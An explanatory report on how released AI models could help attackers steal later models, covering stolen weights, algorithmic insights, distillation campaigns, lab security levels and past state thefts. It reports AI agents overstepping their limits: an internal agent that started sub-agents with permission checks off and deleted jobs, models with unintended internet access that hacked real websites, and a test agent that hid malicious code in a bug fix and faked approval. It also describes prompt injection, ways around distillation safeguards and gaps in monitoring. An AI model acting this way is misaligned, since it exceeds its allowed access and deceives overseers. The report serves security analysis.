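# How released AI models could help attackers steal the next ones

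## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and what does a thief gain?

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train large AI models and sell access to them. Their most capable products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Some frontier models are good at hacking. They can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them, and carry out many of the steps of a break-in. Labs are also attractive targets for hackers, because what they own costs a great deal to make and very little to copy. An attacker could use a released model to break into a lab and steal its next one. The stolen model, free of the restrictions on the released one, could then help with another theft. This cycle, in which access to one model makes the theft of a later one more likely, is the theft loop.

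How fast the loop runs, if it runs at all, depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. An amateur who could never have broken into a company alone may gain a lot, while a state agency with hundreds of skilled hackers may gain mostly speed. Success against a well-defended target depends heavily on zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Because no patch exists for these flaws, even an organisation that installs every update on time is vulnerable.

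A thief can steal four things from an AI lab: model weights, the know-how for making models, access to unreleased models, and discoveries that models have made and the lab has kept secret.

### Weights

A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. They start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights in tiny steps to improve the model's outputs. Everything the model can do afterwards depends on the weights. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

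Training a model to produce its weights is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 on a single graphics processor would have taken thousands of years. Training has become more expensive since then. Yet by the estimate RAND used, GPT-4's weights take up several terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Copying them costs almost nothing, and the thief gets the model without paying for the data, computing and failed experiments behind it. The lab still has its own copy, so nothing visibly goes missing.

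According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. Running GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The job is probably a little harder than this suggests, because a very large model has to be spread over many processors at once, which takes specialised software and engineers who understand it. An unreleased model with an unusual design could take a team months of work or much more. But an intruder who has reached the weights can probably reach some of the lab's code too. The lasting constraint is computing power. Running one copy to answer one user's questions is cheap, but running thousands of copies to hunt for software flaws around the clock takes something like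 a data centre.

The size of the weights file helps protect it, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a short document. Most staff and programs do not need to read the raw weights, so a lab can put them behind interfaces that let users run the model but not copy it. But a commercial model has to be online for its customers, which limits how far a lab can isolate it, and a thief can compress the file to shorten the transfer. An insider or a compromised supplier may not need to send the file over the network at all.

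After a theft, the lab can fix the vulnerability and call in the authorities, and it may be able to trace a leaked copy if it hid an identifying mark in each one, but none of this gets the model back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in that took a frontier model's weights. There is also little planning for the aftermath of a theft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. A policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. Playbooks for responding to an AI security incident, which still need to be developed, ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

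### Stolen, rented and open models

Most people who use a frontier model send requests to the lab's computers, where the model runs, and get back only the answers. This lets the lab add safeguards, including refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Only the refusals are in the weights. The other safeguards depend on separate software and people at the lab, so a thief who copies the weights avoids them. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

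For a state, avoiding monitoring may matter more than avoiding refusals. Someone who plans an intrusion with a rented model sends a foreign company a running record of targets, methods and mistakes. The company can read it, warn the victims and close the account. It can also tighten a filter when it discovers a new kind of abuse, or retire the model. A thief with a stolen copy keeps that record private and can use the model for as long as they have machines to run it on.

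Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and use them as freely as a thief could use stolen ones. Stealing a model therefore benefits an attacker only to the extent that its uplift exceeds that of the best open model or the best rented model with its safeguards in place, whichever provides more. This advantage is largest when the stolen model is unreleased and well ahead of everything public. It shrinks as open models improve and disappears once an equally good model is free to download.

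Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An attacker needs only to be able to query the stronger model, and gets an imitation instead of a copy. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to this kind of attack, rates the difficulty as low to moderate, at a fraction of the cost of the original, if the owner does not limit access or the number of queries. The guide adds that an attacker can look for weaknesses in the imitation before attacking the real model. An attacker cannot distill a model they have no way to query, which is one reason to steal an unreleased model's weights.

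Money is a weaker motive for stealing model weights than it seems. In a quick blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profitably sell public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that nobody could yet rent and that gave unusually good value. If that is right, a state that stole weights would more likely use them quietly for spying, research or further hacking, and the lab would be less likely to discover the theft through a product on the market.

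### Algorithmic insights

Labs also hold the methods, code and know-how for training a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report on weights, calls these "algorithmic insights" and sorts them by when they apply. Some improve training, such as a better architecture or better data cleaning. Others improve a model after its main training, and a third group makes a finished model run faster or perform better in use.

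Stolen training methods are valuable because they save computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold saving per year. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight or nine times the computing for the same result. To a country short of chips, stealing the methods could be worth as much as smuggling the hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of better methods, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered the final training run but not earlier research. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

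A lab can lock a file of weights in one place, but its insights are spread across code on developers' machines, internal documents, chat messages, slides, and people who go to conferences and change jobs. Some of the most valuable insights are also small. Specialists at the workshop behind the RAND study said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They judged spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures, to be highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A spy doesn't need a hacking model to learn a secret in conversation, so the theft loop matters less for small ideas than for large ones.

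A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, so a thief has to take the files. Leaked code also keeps circulating. In September 2026, Mistral denied a new breach after code appeared for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code looked a lot like material from a leak that May. Stolen weights can also reveal methods, because some of a lab's innovations are visible in the finished model.

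Some stolen insights give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years. The advantage may end when a better technique replaces the stolen one or when other researchers discover it independently. Until then, unlike stolen weights, the insight helps with every new model the thief trains. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. Stealing this method before it was published would not have given the thief a model to run, but it could have helped them make each of their own models far more usable.

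To use a stolen training recipe, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can still sell the recipe to someone who has them. Techniques used after the main training require far fewer resources, and small teams can apply them to open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of progress to these techniques. After a theft, the victim can restrict who knows its remaining secrets and try to stay ahead. But it may never learn of the theft, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a rival stole a method or worked it out independently.

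### Access without permission

A thief can also use a model without copying its weights, by running it on the lab's own computers through stolen credentials or other unauthorised access. This happened in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had given only to selected users. A small group got in on launch day through an outside contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. On 23 April the group reportedly still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were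 affected.

Stealing access doesn't require moving terabytes out of the lab, so access is the easiest of the four to steal for anyone who can find a weak supplier or a careless employee, and also the easiest to take back. The lab can revoke the credentials and may be able to see from its logs what the intruders asked for. Until then, filters and monitoring can still work if the lab applies them to that route, though a model in internal testing may have fewer of them. The intruders keep whatever they learned or produced before the lab shut them out, including any zero-days the model found and any answers they saved for distillation.

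### Unpublished discoveries

Frontier models now produce results that are themselves worth stealing. On 2 December 2026, three US government cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

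*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing, and that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and make its own progress on breaking encryption. A mathematical result like this can leak in a document or a conversation, as easily as an algorithmic insight can. The thief may need a lot of computing to use it, as with a training recipe.

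Such a discovery keeps its value until the people who depend on the weak system replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended, but much of the world will take longer. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. New encryption won't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so those secrets remain at risk even after the switch. However, two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may well do the same without stealing anything, in which case a thief would gain only a head start.

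The victim of this kind of theft can make the stolen knowledge useless by getting the flaw fixed, a remedy the other thefts don't allow. To do that it has to tell people, and a warning also gives attackers a hint of where to look. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this dilemma in its account of that week. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses exist, withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Zero-days that a lab's model finds in testing pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Until the software's makers issue patches, anyone who steals a list of them has ready-made ways into other people's systems, and quite possibly into the lab's own.

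## How could releasing one model help someone steal the next?

One model can help someone steal the next in four ways. A released model can help hackers break into the lab that made it. A stolen model, free of safeguards, can help them attack its successor. Labs also use their own models to write code and run systems, which gives an intruder more to attack. Finally, release lets rivals copy a model by distillation, and if the lab blocks that, they have more reason to steal the weights. No public case yet shows the whole cycle, but parts of it are already visible.

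### Breaking in with a released model

To steal from a lab, attackers have to find a way in, move from the first machine to more important ones, locate what they want and get it out unnoticed. A model that speeds up these steps lets the same team attack more often. If it also carries them out well, each attack is more likely to succeed, and less skilled people can try.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group that the company links to Russian state espionage automated much of its work, from setting up phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise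 an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones by hand.

These spies targeted ministries, embassies and drone makers rather than AI labs. But they reached some of their targets through suppliers, and labs have many suppliers too. Criminals in the same report also went through a supplier. They broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intruder started with one stolen developer token, a kind of password for programs, and had full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

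Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards than the ones these hackers used. A lab can therefore release a model and still withhold much of the help it could give hackers. Such safeguards matter more with each release. Anthropic rated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as better at hacking overall than anything it had released before. Account checks are easier to get around than these safeguards. Some of the criminals stole a victim's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacker can also use any lab's model to attack any other lab, so a lab with careful filters is still exposed to its competitors' releases.

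### Using a stolen model against its successor

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable is on general sale with broad filters, while only invited organisations can use Mythos. The weights are identical, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos too. Restricting access to Mythos doesn't prevent this, and selling Fable widely probably puts the same weights on many more machines.

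The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested roughly what such a thief would get. In July 2026 it switched off the normal safeguards on several models, gave them internet access and ran one hacking challenge 122 times. According to the commentary, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real targets across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. It had also picked the wrong project. A thief would get a model that is capable at hacking but unreliable, and would have to supervise it or accept its mistakes.

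How much hacking ability a stolen model adds depends on what the thief could already use. The blogger thinks that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is as capable as Mythos 5 and far easier to get hold of. This is an untested opinion, but if it is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little. Anthropic also has an unreleased model, Model 2, which it revealed in its August report and intends to keep for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone who stole Model 2 would have an advantage over every other attacker and over defenders at other companies.

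A thief may also learn something about a lab's later models from a stolen one. An attacker who has the weights can spend weeks, unnoticed, finding inputs that make the model misbehave. Models from the same lab tend to share training methods and data, so some of these weaknesses probably carry over to the next model. Knowing them would be especially useful to the attacker if the lab uses that model to work on its own systems.

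### Attacking the lab's own AI agents

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and for work that agents do on their own. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

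Agents need access to code, computers and often passwords to do this work, and an intruder who takes control of an agent gets the same access. Intruders can try to do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, in the hope that the agent will follow them. Agents can also write more code than people have time to check. On a network where agents run commands at all hours, an intruder doing the same is harder to spot.

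An accident at Anthropic shows how much freedom an agent can end up with. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. People found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

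Elsewhere the monitoring is uneven. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's automated monitors read all the reasoning of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and less of the rest. The security incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched. Zvi adds that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

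Anthropic argues that hijacked agents may be rarer than this suggests. If prompt injection worked reliably, criminals would already be using it on a large scale to get free use of expensive models, and nobody has found a significant operation of that kind. This is decent evidence about ordinary crime but weaker evidence about a state, which might need to hijack only one agent, once, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

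Attackers could exploit a lab's agents even if the lab never released a model, but a release lets them practise. They can try hidden instructions on the public model, see which ones work, and save those for a closely related model inside the lab.

### Copying by distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so the copier doesn't have to break in. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the quality of the imitation depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much computing power it has. Labs forbid such copying in their terms of use, and Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. Chinese companies therefore use proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false identities or with stolen cards and pass the companies' requests to the models.

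Toner (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee, summarised Anthropic's disclosure that February that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google had stopped a similar effort that used more than 100,000 prompts to target the reasoning of its Gemini model. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* ties the copying directly to release. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

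By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's misuse report attributes new campaigns to seven labs based in China and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | collected Claude's written reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | passed customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers |
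| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | extracted and cleaned reasoning, and had Claude grade other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they make Alibaba look more exceptional than it was. It averaged around 1.6 million exchanges a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million, while DeepSeek averaged almost 900,000. Of the other two labs, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' questions and the American models' answers. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek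 and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Some of the growth since February may also come from better detection. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the copiers gained. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. By that standard, even the smallest campaign in the table had far more material than it needed, but how much the copies improved is still unknown.

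The theft loop depends on whether the copies are good at hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because these aren't copied along with the answers. Anthropic later found that a distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the transcripts contain little on the subject. Zhipu specifically sought hacking ability before it released GLM 5.3. It turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles and had another American lab's best model solve them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to mark the answers. If the blogger is right about how capable GLM 5.3 is, attackers may already have some of what a theft would give them, without anyone having stolen any weights.

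### What labs do about distillation

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban them together, and it can demand proof of identity. It also uses filters to detect requests typical of distillation. Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases the notes Claude writes between the steps of a task. Fable 5.1 stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting at the hidden reasoning.

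Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. According to the commentary on the August report, the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, while results in biology were mixed. Anthropic admits that someone who tries to bypass them may well succeed. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then ran a large campaign with the ones that worked. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. In June, the American think tank CNAS (2026) judged existing defences insufficient and called for action to punish and deter the companies involved.

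Keeping a model off the market works better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. But contractors did get into Mythos Preview in the April break-in described earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of what appears to be the same break-in from an outside tip. The contractors had access for roughly two weeks, and Zvi thinks distillation is by far the most worrying thing they could have used it for.

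### Why weights are getting harder to protect

According to the commentary, Anthropic's August report names three trends that make the company's weights harder to protect. The company keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with better security than others. Models are improving faster than defences mature, so determined attackers become too sophisticated for labs to stop reliably. And as labs close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The section on protecting weights in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, already excluded attacks by states but mentioned none of these trends.

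A lab needs far more computing to serve a released model to millions of customers than to test it in-house, and each new data centre brings more machines and more people. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic's own policy requires it to guard against employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply the company with computing. Those employees may or may not be a serious threat, but a lab has less control over a supplier's staff than over its own.

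The claim that attackers are pulling ahead is harder to assess, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws. Anthropic offers it as a judgement. The future of the loop depends most on whether it is true, as the arithmetic below shows.

Copiers who are blocked by a lab may switch to a less guarded model rather than try to steal one. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking ability from Fable, but the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another lab's leading model, expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. Nothing suggests that they tried to steal weights. As long as one good model is poorly guarded, querying it will usually be easier than stealing a better one. The pressure to steal should grow when all the leading labs guard their models well, or when the best model isn't for sale. Even then, a company that can run fake accounts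 can't necessarily break into a data centre. It would probably need help from a state or an insider.

### The arithmetic of the loop

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured its numbers for a real lab. Suppose that an intrusion has k stages, that the attacker gets through each with probability p, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at another. A single attempt then succeeds with probability p^k. If attackers make n independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one theft in that year is:

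1 − (1 − p^k)^n

Take six stages: getting in, keeping a foothold, gaining higher privileges, reaching the systems that hold the weights, copying the file and getting it out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls along much the same path, from initial entry to final extraction. With ten attempts a year, the results are:

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a theft within a year |
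|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 11.8% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 26.2% | 95% |

Raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 at each of six steps nearly triples the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attacker who relied on extra attempts alone would need about 30 a year instead of ten to get the same result. AI agents can plausibly help attackers both succeed at each step and make more attempts.

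Releasing a better model adds the most risk through attackers of middling skill, who are already good enough to have a real chance of success. An amateur whose chance of success at each stage rises from 0.1 to 0.2 still has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding in a year. A team that starts at 0.8 will almost certainly succeed even without the released model.

The lab can respond by making stages harder or by adding new ones. If attackers' chance of passing each stage has risen to 0.6, two more stages of the same difficulty bring the yearly chance of theft back down to about 16%. A single very strong barrier that cuts the chance at one stage from 0.6 to 0.2 also cancels out the attackers' improvement at all six. A limit on how fast data can leave the building might be a barrier of this kind, because being better at finding software flaws doesn't reduce the amount of data an attacker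 has to move. But a model that helps the attacker switch off the limit would remove that protection.

Now suppose that each release raises p by 10%, and that the lab's improvements before the next release lower it by 5%. After four releases, p rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and the yearly chance of theft rises from 15% to 37%. If the lab instead lowers p by 10% each time, the yearly chance falls from 15% to 12%. The risk grows only if attackers gain more from each release than defenders, who can also use the new models.

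The calculation so far covers only the help that attackers get from released models. Suppose that a stolen model raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, and that for one year it remains better than anything else the thief could use. The first theft then raises the chance of a second during that year from 15% to 38%. That is a serious increase, but a long chain of thefts is still unlikely on these numbers, because most stolen models would go out of date before they helped to steal another. One theft would lead to the next sooner if stolen models gave a bigger advantage or kept it for longer.

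Assuming the stages are independent can make the estimate too low. A single stolen credential may open several stages at once, as in the intrusion that took three hours. If one credential gets the attacker through three of the six stages, only four obstacles remain in total, and at p = 0.5 the yearly chance rises from 15% to 48%. Attackers also don't have to start again after every failure. Someone who can retry each of the six stages once without being noticed has a 75% chance of passing each one instead of 50%, which raises the yearly chance from 15% to 86%. The Russian group's agents automated this kind of retry by rebuilding malware until security products missed it.

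In other ways, the formula overestimates the chance of theft. It treats attempts as independent, but they all target the same lab, with the same strengths and weaknesses. If there is a 50% chance that the lab has no weakness the attacker can use, the chance of theft can't exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. A failed attack may also alert the lab, which can then fix the flaw. And a hacking model may help with some stages of an attack but hardly at all with others, such as bribing an employee.

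### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates when China would steal a frontier model from OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional American lab. The forecast draws partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, and Dean says many of its predictions are highly uncertain.

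Dean starts from RAND's five security levels. A lab at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers the standard operations of state agencies, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. To qualify for a level in the forecast, a lab needs a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that class who spends up to two months trying to steal its weights. If six such attackers tried in a year, and their chances of success were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one succeeded.

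At the end of 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 2 for model weights, assuming that about 1,000 employees at the leading labs worked with them, and thought Google might be at level 3. Dean forecast that American labs would reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. China, about six months behind, would steal OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The US government would find out within a month and help the lab improve its security, but getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year.

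Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. A spy would need to take only a kilobyte of the most important information in a month, compared with two terabytes for a model. (Dean calls this a million times less data, but it is about two billion times less.) A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough. Dean assumed that 0.5% to 1% of the staff with access would be passing on secrets, based on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. At those rates, a group of 200 people would have a 63% to 87% chance of including at least one spy.

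In this forecast, a theft makes the next one harder because the lab and the government respond to it. In the arithmetic above, p rises when the thief gets the model, then falls as security tightens. The loop could still run again before that happens, so a lab that takes a year to respond is much worse off than one that takes a few weeks.

The security levels have turned out roughly as Dean expected, or slightly worse. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that puts both companies at or just below level 3. Dean also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026. The distillation campaigns that summer don't look like the work of a single project, since they came from separate companies, although some used the same networks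 of fake accounts.

The central prediction is for early 2027, so it is too early to judge. Even a theft at that time won't necessarily be evidence for the theft loop, because Dean's spies could take a lab's secrets without AI, and someone with authorised access to the weights might not need much help either. To attribute a theft to the loop, investigators would have to find out whether the thieves used a model and whether they could have succeeded without it.

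## What have states managed to steal before?

States stole closely guarded technology long before AI could help them. If a state could steal a lab's secrets anyway with ordinary spies and hackers, a released model adds less danger. Past thefts also show how long victims take to notice and how much thieves can build with what they stole.

### Bombs, fighters and memory chips

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project kept its work on the atomic bomb behind guarded fences, and most of its workers didn't know what they were making. The Soviet Union still got the design from insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been passing secrets to the Soviets since 1941, came to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, with a British team and in 1945 handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed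 on information about it, so Soviet scientists could check one spy's account against the other's.

The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of the American one. But Fuchs had given the Soviets only a description, not plutonium, and they spent much of the four years before the test finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants. The historian David Holloway estimated that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, one of the most successful thefts in history saved them two or three years.

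By 2007, Chinese hackers had begun breaking into companies involved in the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that they had copied several terabytes of data, though they apparently didn't get the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, explains in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that the hackers targeted the less secure of the project's many companies and worked their way from there into others. He puts the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property alone at more than $50 billion.

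A Chinese fighter that looks a lot like the F-35 first flew in 2012. It used Russian engines, because making a good jet engine takes metalworking skills that nobody can get by downloading files. A later version took more than a decade to enter service.

Know-how spreads faster when the people who have it change employers. According to TechSpot, Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing an advanced process for making DRAM, the working memory of computers. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people with leaking it to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker that a city government had helped to fund. One researcher, who was leaving Samsung for CXMT, had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand (as 96.3 Jack FM reported), which leaves no trace on a company's network.

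CXMT mass-produced this class of chip only seven years after its founding. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (VnExpress) also reports that prosecutors found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's, and that CXMT technicians got secrets from Korea's SK hynix through a subcontractor in 2020. According to Chae (2026), *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's"), a former Samsung manager who had received a heavy sentence for his part admitted on appeal that the process was Samsung's. CXMT had the process, the money for factories, and engineers who had spent years making the same product. An AI developer with plenty of chips and a few recruits from a leading lab would be in a similar position.

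### Thefts that led to more thefts

In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of some American officials who dealt with China. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, its servers issue a digital pass and sign it with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, so they could make their own passes. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw that Microsoft didn't know about, it also worked for business and government accounts.

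The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people as victims, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The emails were useful immediately because the hackers didn't need to manufacture anything to use them.

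Nobody knows how the hackers got the key, but they had been inside Microsoft's network before. In 2021 they got in through the computer of an engineer at a company that Microsoft had bought. They had probably compromised the computer before the purchase, and Microsoft then connected it to its network. They looked for documents on how Microsoft manages identities and logins. Microsoft thinks this break-in probably led to the one in 2023, but has no specific evidence.

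Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft a few months later by guessing the password of an old test account. From late November 2023 they read the email of senior leaders and security staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves. In January, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or AI systems. By March, it had found that they were using passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to break into more systems, and that they had reached some of its source code.

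Here, one theft enabled another without AI, and there are older examples. In 2011, hackers stole secret data behind the login devices of the security company RSA and used it to attack Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35. Lockheed said it stopped them. The review board links the RSA theft to the same Chinese group that read the officials' email in 2023. Ladish describes another Chinese theft, of 22 million US government personnel records. Some listed debts, relationships and foreign contacts, information a spy agency needs to find insiders it can blackmail.

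When attackers use stolen passwords and keys to steal more, the victim can stop the cycle by replacing them, but a stolen model would still be good at hacking after the lab had replaced them all.

### AI secrets at Google and OpenAI

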